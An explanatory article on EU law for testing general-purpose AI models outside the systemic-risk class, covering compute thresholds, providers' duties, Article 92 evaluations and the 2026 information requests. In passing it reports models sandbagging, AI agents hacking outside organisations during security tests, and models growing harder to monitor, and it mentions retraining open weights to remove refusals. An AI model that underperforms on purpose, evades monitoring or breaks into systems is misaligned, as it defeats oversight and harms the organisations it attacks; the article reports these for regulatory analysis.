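# Government evaluation of general-purpose AI models not classified as posing systemic risk

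## General-purpose models, the systemic-risk line and what developers must report

In government evaluation of general-purpose AI models, public bodies test or inspect AI models that can do many kinds of task, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates these models in detail. It classifies the most capable or far-reaching ones as posing "systemic risk" and places the heaviest duties on their developers. Here, "ordinary model" means a general-purpose model without that classification.

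Public bodies also test ordinary models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can check whether a developer has met its legal duties. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have tested Chinese models, China has its own tests for public AI services before launch, and a Dutch regulator has tested the voting advice that chatbots give. How much these tests add depends on what the developer has already had to test and disclose. EU law requires developers of ordinary models to produce a fair amount of paperwork but doesn't require any particular test.

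### Models, products and providers

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

The European Commission explains in its answers to frequent questions that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, before it becomes what the Act calls an AI system. The rules for systems depend on their use. According to the Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, software that sorts job applicants' CVs counts as high-risk, and a ban on "nudification" apps takes effect in December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever people later do with it. If the same language model is used in a CV sorter and a homework helper, the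 two products are subject to different rules, but the model developer's duties stay the same.

Those duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Offering the model through a programming interface, a download page or a phone app counts as placing it on the market, even if it is free. Providers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside. An employer who buys chatbot licences for staff is not a provider, and someone who adapts another company's model usually is not one either. The Commission treats the adapter as a new provider only if the change is significant, which roughly means that the adaptation used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Few adaptations come near that threshold, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

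The legal meaning of "model" is also broader than the commercial one. The Commission counts everything one provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the initial training on a mass of data) as a single model. A release with a new name and better scores may therefore legally be the same model as an earlier release. If the earlier release reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply, the provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

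### The two compute figures

The Act's definition contains no numerical threshold, so the developer of a modest model may be unsure whether it applies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a threshold. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

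The Commission picked 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The guidelines allow for exceptions to the 10^23 FLOP threshold in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold and generates text, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can do many things. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The threshold still covers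 many models. In July 2025 The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act elsewhere defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes such capabilities when cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model of about 100 billion parameters trained on the same 17 trillion tokens would reach that threshold. (Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the calculation.) A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold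 through a procedure with its own criteria. The risks are large-scale. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from March 2025, mentions lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

The two thresholds count computing differently. For the 10^23 figure, providers count only the computing that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 figure, they must also count, for instance, the computing that generated artificial training data, unless those data are public. They need not count the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which one model, often a smaller one, learns from the outputs of another. A developer can therefore transfer some of the ability of a model trained with a great deal of computing to one whose own total may stay well under 10^25.

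The threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the 2023 threshold of 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 keeps the same figure. Raising it would keep the systemic-risk class small, as its drafters intended, but would also move some models out of that class and release their providers from the duty to test them.

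### What a provider owes in each class

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, with an exemption for open-source releases. The provider must write technical documentation that covers the model's training and testing process "and the results of its evaluation", keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request it for them. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

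Only that summary is for the general public. According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office's template covers the main datasets, a narrative description of web material that includes the top domain names, and details of data processing relevant to copyright and illegal content. A reader would learn something about the model's origins but almost nothing about its capabilities.

Article 55 places four additional duties on providers of models classified as posing systemic risk. They must evaluate their models using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against theft and intrusion.

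| Duty under the AI Act | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with open-source exemption | Model with systemic-risk classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office (Article 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream developers (Article 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
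| Representative in the EU, for a provider based elsewhere (Article 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

The AI Act therefore does not require the provider of an ordinary model to test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a pathogen or break into a network. The European Commission likewise does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to meet the safety and security obligations unless it has designated their model. Article 53 requires providers to document their testing, including the results, but it names no dangerous capability to test for, so a company that has tested only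 mathematics and coding has only those scores to document.

There is a reasonable case for not testing models below the systemic-risk line. Hundreds of models count as general-purpose, many from small firms, and serious testing for biological or cyber risk needs scarce experts. The Act also assumes that systemic risks are specific to the most advanced models, so testing the rest would mostly confirm that they can do less. The difficulty is that testing might also find exceptions.

 

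The weakness of the systemic-risk line is that "most advanced" is a moving standard. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as the field advances. A capability that put a model at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today, but that doesn't make it less useful to a criminal. Society may have adapted since then, for example with better defences, or it may not have. Training compute is also an imperfect guide to capability, since distillation can give a small model some of the abilities of a larger one. The duties on products built on a model fill some of the gap. The maker of a high-risk system must meet safety requirements for that system, but those requirements cover its intended use, not everything the underlying model could do.

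### The open-source exemption

Providers of some freely released models have even fewer obligations. Article 53 exempts them from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and preparing information for downstream developers, and Article 54 exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing a model does not reveal what it was trained on. These exemptions do not apply to models classified as posing systemic risk.

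Its conditions are stricter than the everyday use of "open" suggests. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, qualifies only if its licence lets people freely obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. Under the guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence limits it to research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of monthly users. The provider may not charge for the model, though it may sell optional support. The licence may include proportionate terms that restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use, including its capabilities and limitations.

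The exemption removes the file where the AI Office would otherwise look for the developer's own test results. But anyone can download the model, so a public body can examine it without waiting for the developer's permission.

### The Code of Practice

Article 53 leaves open what counts as adequate documentation or an adequate copyright policy in practice. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers, while its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models classified as posing systemic risk. The provider of an ordinary model can therefore sign the whole Code without taking on a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, although it may choose to adopt the safety commitments.

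Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not create a legal presumption of it. The AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other means and, according to the guidelines, may receive more requests for information and access to its models. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were not listed. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code restricts innovation, but must still comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025).

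The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models under Article 92, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Commission note about providers of the most advanced models, describes technical talks with companies as the first tool and formal powers as a step for when talks are not enough.

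### Kinds of evaluation and access

"Evaluation" covers several different activities, one of which is benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand programming problems, that lets testers compare models on equal terms. Scores can be too high if the questions have leaked into the training data, or too low if the test limits the model's attempts or tools. A model that fails a hacking task with one attempt and no tools may pass with ten attempts and a command line, so a poor result shows only what the model did under those conditions.

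In red-teaming, testers search for failures instead of working through a fixed list. They reword requests, invent cover stories or split a forbidden question into several innocent ones. Finding one failure proves that it is possible, but finding none is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on how hard the testers tried. If a model complies with one harmful request in 200, a tester who makes 20 independent attempts will see no failure about nine times in ten.

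A safeguards test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how easily users can get around the refusals. It does not measure capability. A model may be able to write malicious software but refuse to do so, and it will then look harmless on a refusal benchmark. This distinction especially matters for open-weight models, because a user with modest technical skill can retrain a downloaded copy until it stops refusing.

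In a document check, an official reads the provider's file, without using the model, to see whether the required parts are present and consistent. This is the natural way to find a missing copyright policy or an implausible compute estimate, but it cannot show that the model behaves as the file describes.

The tester's level of access also limits a test. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and sees outputs, as a customer does. This is enough for most benchmarks and much red-teaming, and it tests the product as people use it, including any filters the company has placed around the model. But the tester often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, and the company can quickly change either one.

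White-box access extends to the model's weights, code or internal state. A tester with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals and then measure what it can do without them, or study its internal activity for signs of hidden behaviour. Publishing the weights gives everyone this part of white-box access, but not the training data, training code or records of computing use, so answering questions about copyright or the 10^25 threshold may still require documents from the provider. Testing downloaded weights also reveals little about the filters on the company's own website, and testing through the website reveals little about what the model can do without those filters.

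### "Ordinary" outside the European Union

The United States, the United Kingdom and China have no classification identical to the EU's. CAISI and UK AISI test Chinese models without first determining their EU classification, which would not change either body's powers. "Ordinary" is a term of EU law, so applying it to such a test means asking how the AI Act would treat the model if its provider placed it on the EU market.

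Outsiders often can't answer that question with certainty. A model is classified as posing systemic risk as soon as it meets the legal condition, whether or not its provider has told the Commission. If a developer has not published a model's training compute, outsiders have to estimate it, and a model with no announced classification may already have passed 10^25 FLOP.

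## The EU's power to test an ordinary model for legal compliance

The provider of an ordinary model must document it, but the documents can be incomplete or wrong. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also had the power to test the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, though many accounts of that article mention only the most advanced models. The AI Office may test an ordinary model only to find out whether the provider has met its legal duties, and only after finding that the information it has gathered is insufficient.

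### The two grounds for an evaluation

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose AI model. Paragraph 1(a) allows an evaluation "to assess compliance of the provider with obligations under this Regulation" if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Paragraph 1(b) allows an evaluation to investigate the systemic risks of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in particular after the Act's scientific panel of independent experts issues a reasoned warning, called a qualified alert. Only paragraph 1(b) is limited to models classified as posing systemic risk.

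Two other articles support this reading. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine providers that deny access to their models, and it names both general-purpose models and general-purpose models with systemic risk. Naming the first would be pointless if the AI Office could evaluate only the second. *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to providers of both kinds of model.

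Because the most advanced models get most of the attention, readers can easily miss that the EU can also demand access to other models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) introduces the new powers as powers over the developers of the world's most powerful models, although it later describes Article 92 without that limit. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* mentions only frontier labs and frontier models. A small provider that relied on such summaries might wrongly conclude that the EU could never demand access to its model.

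The provider of an ordinary model should be able to avoid a test by answering the AI Office's questions fully and convincingly. But if a model is classified as posing systemic risk, the AI Office can investigate those risks even if the provider has answered every question.

However, the Act does not define "insufficient". On a narrow reading, information is insufficient only if something is missing. On a broader reading, it is also insufficient if the AI Office cannot tell from it whether the provider has complied, for instance because the test scores look too good. The broader reading seems more plausible because Article 101 also punishes incorrect and misleading answers, which the AI Office would struggle to detect if a complete but false file were enough to prevent a test.

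Testing a model can help check whether its provider has met duties that consist of paperwork, because the paperwork describes the model and a tester can compare the two. If the provider has told its customers that the model handles long documents well, the tester can try some long documents. If the model recites many pages of a source that the public summary of training content omits, the summary may be inadequate. A test under paragraph 1(a) cannot establish that an ordinary model is unlawfully dangerous, because Article 53 sets no safety standard.

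### From monitoring to testing

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. A case can start with the Office's own monitoring or with a complaint. Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, have a right to complain under Article 89 (reproduced in *Article 89 Monitoring Actions* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Their complaints must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and give reasons.

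The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened just before the enforcement powers took effect. It is confidential but not anonymous, and complainants must show that they are downstream providers. The public can use a separate form, the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. A novelist who suspects that a provider ignores its own copyright policy therefore can't use either form. An employee of the provider can use a third channel, an anonymous tool for whistleblowers.

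Downstream providers know the models well, but they may be reluctant to complain. Many of them depend commercially on the company they would be accusing, as Uuk (2026) points out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The accused company could raise its prices, degrade downstream providers' access or cut them off.

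Next, the Commission may request the documentation that the provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to RGPD's copy of *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. The additional information matters because a provider's standard file may not contain the evidence behind its statements. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

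The AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, before it requests access to the model, and before the Commission requests measures. Before an access request, the Act suggests discussing the provider's internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risks. Only the testing is very relevant to an ordinary model.

If the information is still insufficient, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, a body of representatives of the member states, before it evaluates the model. It does not need the Board's approval. The Commission can then request access to the model. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusal.

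### Measures and fines

Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. For an ordinary model this will usually mean finishing a document, publishing a better summary or appointing a representative in the EU. The Commission can request measures to reduce risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", which a check of paperwork is unlikely to do.

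The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In September 2026, after incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned this power for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Article 93 doesn't limit the power to models classified as posing systemic risk, but it requires every measure to be "necessary and appropriate". Withdrawing a harmless model over minor gaps in its documentation would hardly meet that standard. A provider that refused for years to produce any documentation would have a weaker case against withdrawal.

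Article 101 caps fines for intentional or negligent infringements at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to providers that ignore an information request or deny access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these two failures, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 doesn't contain one. A provider that has complied with all its other duties can therefore still risk the full fine by refusing to let the AI Office evaluate its model.

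The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, €15 million is the higher figure and is therefore the maximum fine, however small the company. The Commission can set a lower fine, and must take into account the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

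### The procedural rules and the dispute over them

The AI Act leaves the practical arrangements to a further regulation. The European Commission published a draft in March 2026 and adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in July. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, and its rules on access do not distinguish between ordinary models and those classified as posing systemic risk.

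In between, the Commission held a four-week consultation. Industry groups objected, including CCIA Europe (2026), an association of computer, communications and internet companies, and BSA (2026), a software association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. Uuk supported most of the draft but asked for parts of it to go further. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the original wording, so readers can see what changed.

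| Point | Draft, March 2026 | Main requests | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Open-ended list, up to the access that employees have | BSA and CCIA Europe: much tighter limits; Uuk: also include versions without safeguards | List kept, but access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Commission may require the provider to "disable and remove" logging | BSA and CCIA Europe: delete; Uuk: keep | Commission may require the provider to "disable" logging |
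| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal right | CCIA Europe: add one | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Uuk: require and publish them | Required |
| Interim measures | Available before proceedings open | CCIA Europe: delete; Uuk: allow them later too | Available before proceedings open |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
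| Reopening a closed case | Possible "at any time" | CCIA Europe: only on significant new evidence | Phrase removed, but the grounds remain open-ended |
| Publishing the results of evaluations | No duty | Uuk: publish redacted summaries | No duty |

Industry gained some time and some procedural rights, but the Commission kept nearly all of its powers over the model.

### Access to the model

The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit for access. Access may include an API (an interface through which software sends requests to the model), internal access, the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Testers may also ask to "inspect and modify" the state of the system while they interact with it. The list is open-ended and can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider must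 also ensure that no technical constraint seriously hampers the test, such as a connection too slow for the testers to finish.

BSA objected most strongly to sharing model weights. They are trade secrets and a target for foreign states and criminals, and anyone who holds a copy can retrain the model for other purposes. BSA thought it contradictory for regulators to require developers to guard their weights and then to hand them over. It also feared that governments with poor security or weak courts would make the same demand. It proposed API access with an audit trail, joint testing, or a secure environment that the developer controls. CCIA Europe wanted regulators to access the model only as a last resort, and normally through an API.

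Uuk answered that testers cannot detect some risks through an API, citing a 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent evaluator. METR warned that its set-up could not reliably detect "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and that it had limited access to information needed to interpret the results.

Uuk's argument is a good one for dangerous capabilities, where a hidden ability could be disastrous, but it is much weaker when the AI Office is checking whether an ordinary model's documentation is accurate. An API is enough to check most statements about what the model can do. Weights might help settle questions about its size or architecture, but the AI Office seems to have little reason to need an employee's access to the whole company. The requirement that access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, which was added after the draft,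 should protect providers of ordinary models most, because their evaluations have the most modest objectives.

Both sides also raised valid concerns about logging. BSA argued that without logs a provider cannot verify that the Commission used its access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe added that switching off logs would conflict with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, although that duty applies only to classified models. Uuk worried that a provider could watch the tests and quietly adapt the model's behaviour to them, which is a real possibility with an API. The final text allows the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The draft contained the same condition, so deleting "and remove" was a small concession.

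As BSA noted, many providers distribute their models through other companies' cloud platforms and may have no legal right to give the Commission access to those platforms. BSA asked for access to be limited to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the final text has no such limit.

### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It usually has to publish a call for expressions of interest, and it can build a standing list from the responses. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the panel because the panel also warns the AI Office about risky models, so its members might evaluate models the panel had flagged. That conflict is most likely with models classified as posing systemic risk, where a qualified alert from the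 panel can lead to an evaluation.

When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, previous appointments, and contracts with any provider over at least the preceding 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Uuk thought this too weak and cited the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. But Uuk also wanted leniency until August 2028, because few people are qualified to test these models and many of them work for the companies. Uuk also proposed barring experts from taking a job with a provider for 12 months after their appointment, but the Commission did not adopt this.

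Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain appropriate security. The provider can submit observations about an expert's independence or qualifications, and the Commission may end the appointment if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the provider's point.

### Urgent measures and the right to reply

The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding (one based on an initial assessment) that the provider has broken the Act.

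CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had exceeded its authority here. It said the AI Act and the EU's product-safety rules allow interim measures only against AI systems, not against the models inside them, and that an implementing regulation cannot create a new power. It also complained that the draft gave providers no right to be heard first. Uuk considered the power indispensable, because a fault in one model can quickly reach every product built on it. The legal objection is serious, and a provider that received such an order would probably raise it in court. The objection should rarely matter for ordinary models, since an incomplete file seldom creates an emergency.

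If proceedings lead to preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply and can request an extension before the deadline. The reply may run to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The 21-day minimum does not apply to requests for access, for which the Commission sets the deadline case by case. BSA wanted a right to an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both normal in EU competition cases. The final text provides only for written observations.

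The provider can also see the Commission's file, but only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. The remaining documents, which can include a competitor's evidence, go unredacted only to the provider's named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who must not share them with the provider. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal documents.

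The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, so a provider whose documentation is still missing cannot wait for the time limit to run out. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to an overall limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Brackwater sells access to a closed language model through an API. The model has 12 billion parameters, and Brackwater trained it on 14 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training took about 10^24 FLOP, which lies between the two thresholds. The model came onto the EU market in March 2026, and nobody has designated it as posing systemic risk. Brackwater's annual turnover is €40 million.

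Brackwater tells its customers that the model works reliably in all 24 official languages of the EU. A Lithuanian company builds a customer-service assistant on it and finds that the model often misunderstands Lithuanian. The company complains to the AI Office that Brackwater has breached Article 53 by not giving it enough information to understand the model's limits.

The AI Office requests the technical documentation. In the section on evaluation, Brackwater describes its internal tests as "satisfactory" but gives no scores. When the AI Office asks for the results, Brackwater sends some for English and explains that it never kept the others. The AI Office can establish that the documentation is incomplete without access to the model, but it still cannot tell whether the statement about 24 languages is true. The information is therefore insufficient, and paragraph 1(a) applies.

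The AI Office might discuss the matter with Brackwater, and the case could end there if the company corrects its documents. If it doesn't, the Office consults the AI Board and the Commission requests API access for, say, 30 days. A tester then gives the model the same reading and instruction tasks in each language. Suppose the model completes 84% of them in English and 41% in Lithuanian.

The poor Lithuanian score breaks no rule, because the AI Act does not require an ordinary model to perform well in Lithuanian. Brackwater's violation is misrepresenting that performance to its customers. It can comply without changing the model by completing its file and publishing the result, so that the Lithuanian company knows what it is buying.

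The purpose of the evaluation also limits what the AI Office should test. In this case, the tester doesn't need the weights or the source code and has no obvious reason to ask the model about pathogens. If Brackwater had claimed in its file that the model refuses all such questions, the tester could ask some to check the claim. If the AI Office suspected that the model belonged in the systemic-risk class, it would follow a different procedure.

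Because 3% of Brackwater's turnover is only €1.2 million, the higher limit of €15 million applies, which is 37.5% of its annual turnover. A fine near that limit for an incomplete file would be hard to defend as proportionate. But if Brackwater refused to give the testers access to its API, that would be a further, deliberate infringement with the same maximum fine.

### The same model as open source

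If Brackwater released the same model under a free and open-source licence and met the conditions for the exemption, the documents at issue would become optional. The missing test scores would then no longer be an infringement, so the Lithuanian company would lose the main basis for its complaint. Only the copyright policy and the public summary of training content would remain to be checked.

The AI Office can also check whether Brackwater qualifies for the exemption. It can read the licence, see whether the company charges for the model and look at what it has published. The statement about 24 languages may still matter, because the published information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations. If that information is misleading enough, the AI Office could argue that Brackwater has not met the conditions, in which case all the duties would apply again. It is unclear how misleading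 the information would have to be.

The AI Office can test the model more easily than before, though it has less to test for. It can run the public weights on its own computers, where Brackwater can't observe the tests. It would not need an access decision, and arguably would not need Article 92 at all, because Article 89 already allows it to take the steps necessary to monitor compliance.

A test could produce some evidence about copyright. If the model reproduces long passages from a newspaper that had opted out of data mining, Brackwater may have ignored the opt-out. But the passages may also have come from a copy on another website, so the test would not prove it. To find out, the AI Office would need records of how the company collected its data, which it can get only by requesting them from Brackwater under Article 91.

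Enforcement is also harder once the weights are public. Brackwater can correct its summary, but it cannot retrieve copies of the model that others have downloaded. BSA described the extreme case, in which thousands of separate installations run an open model that its developer no longer hosts. Withdrawing such a model from the market would do little more than stop new downloads from the original source.

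### Models marketed before August 2025

The transition period delays all of this until 2 August 2027 for older models. PPC Land also gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement against them. If Brackwater had launched its model in June 2025, the Lithuanian company's complaint would be premature, and an evaluation in 2026 would have no Article 53 duties to assess.

The launch date can be disputed, because a version released in 2026 may legally be the same model as one released in early 2025. The provider then has a reason to stress that little has changed, even if its advertising suggests otherwise. The AI Office can reasonably ask for records of the training run before it accepts the earlier date.

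The transition matters less each year for the most advanced models, because companies replace them quickly. It may matter more for ordinary models, since a modest model that works well enough can remain in products for years, and an open-weight model can stay in use long after its developer has lost interest in it.

### No known evaluation by December 2026

No Article 92 evaluation of any model, whether ordinary or classified as posing systemic risk, was publicly known by early December 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2 December 2026) describes the August requests as the first formal use of the new powers. In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents hacked outside organisations. That investigation may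 not involve an evaluation, since it can proceed through questions and documents, and it concerns two of the most advanced developers.

The implementing regulation does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way confidentially. The Commission would have had to consult the AI Board first, which makes complete secrecy harder but not impossible.

The AI Office also still seems to be working out how to do deep evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The questions include who should qualify as an evaluator, how long access should last and what evaluators may publish. The workshop covers only models with systemic risk.

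Staff numbers make it unlikely that ordinary models will get similar attention soon. The unit that exercises these powers had 36 people when they took effect, according to The Next Web. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A unit this small has good reason to start with the few models that could do the most damage. Most providers of ordinary models are much more likely to be asked for documents than for access to their model's weights for testing.

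## The EU's first information requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal demands for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and risk, and more than 30 companies about how they comply with EU copyright rules. The copyright questions matter more for ordinary models, because every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

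The AI Office sent the requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported them on 26 August, after an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported the Commission's confirmation on 1 September, but a spokesman had already confirmed the requests on 26 August, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

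The reports also disagree on what "more than 30" refers to. Euractiv gives it as the number of companies that received copyright questions, while AFP and Borak give it as the total number of recipients. Both may be right. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, so every recipient may have received the general questions and only some of them the additional ones. The Commission did not name the companies, but they are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

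### The two sets of questions

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions covered how developers protect models from theft by people or by an AI. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. It did not send these questions to every leading developer, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months.

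The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Cornelißen reports that, according to Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office. The recipients are therefore not a cross-section of the industry. They may include a small firm that overlooked an email but not a company that published a poor summary and answered its emails.

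### What a "simple request" requires

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term also used in EU competition law. Under that law, a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a simple request, but it does not have to answer unless the Commission follows up with a formal decision. The AI Act is stricter, at least on paper, because it also allows fines for not answering.

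The Commission is likely to escalate in steps. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that doesn't answer that one risks a fine, according to Euractiv. The Commission can then evaluate the model, require changes and fine the provider for the underlying violation. Fortune (2026) reported that it can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

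AFP describes a request as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. It is not an accusation, but if a provider's paperwork has a gap, a careless answer about it can be a second infringement. A provider that doesn't know exactly what its contractors collected from the web would do better to say so than to guess.

### Replies and disputes up to December 2026

Nearly all publicly known follow-up has concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked a popular platform for programmers during security tests, and Anthropic said its models had gained access to three outside organisations. In mid-September the Commission would still not say whether either company had received a formal request.

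By 9 October the AI Office had demanded information from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It did so after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month.

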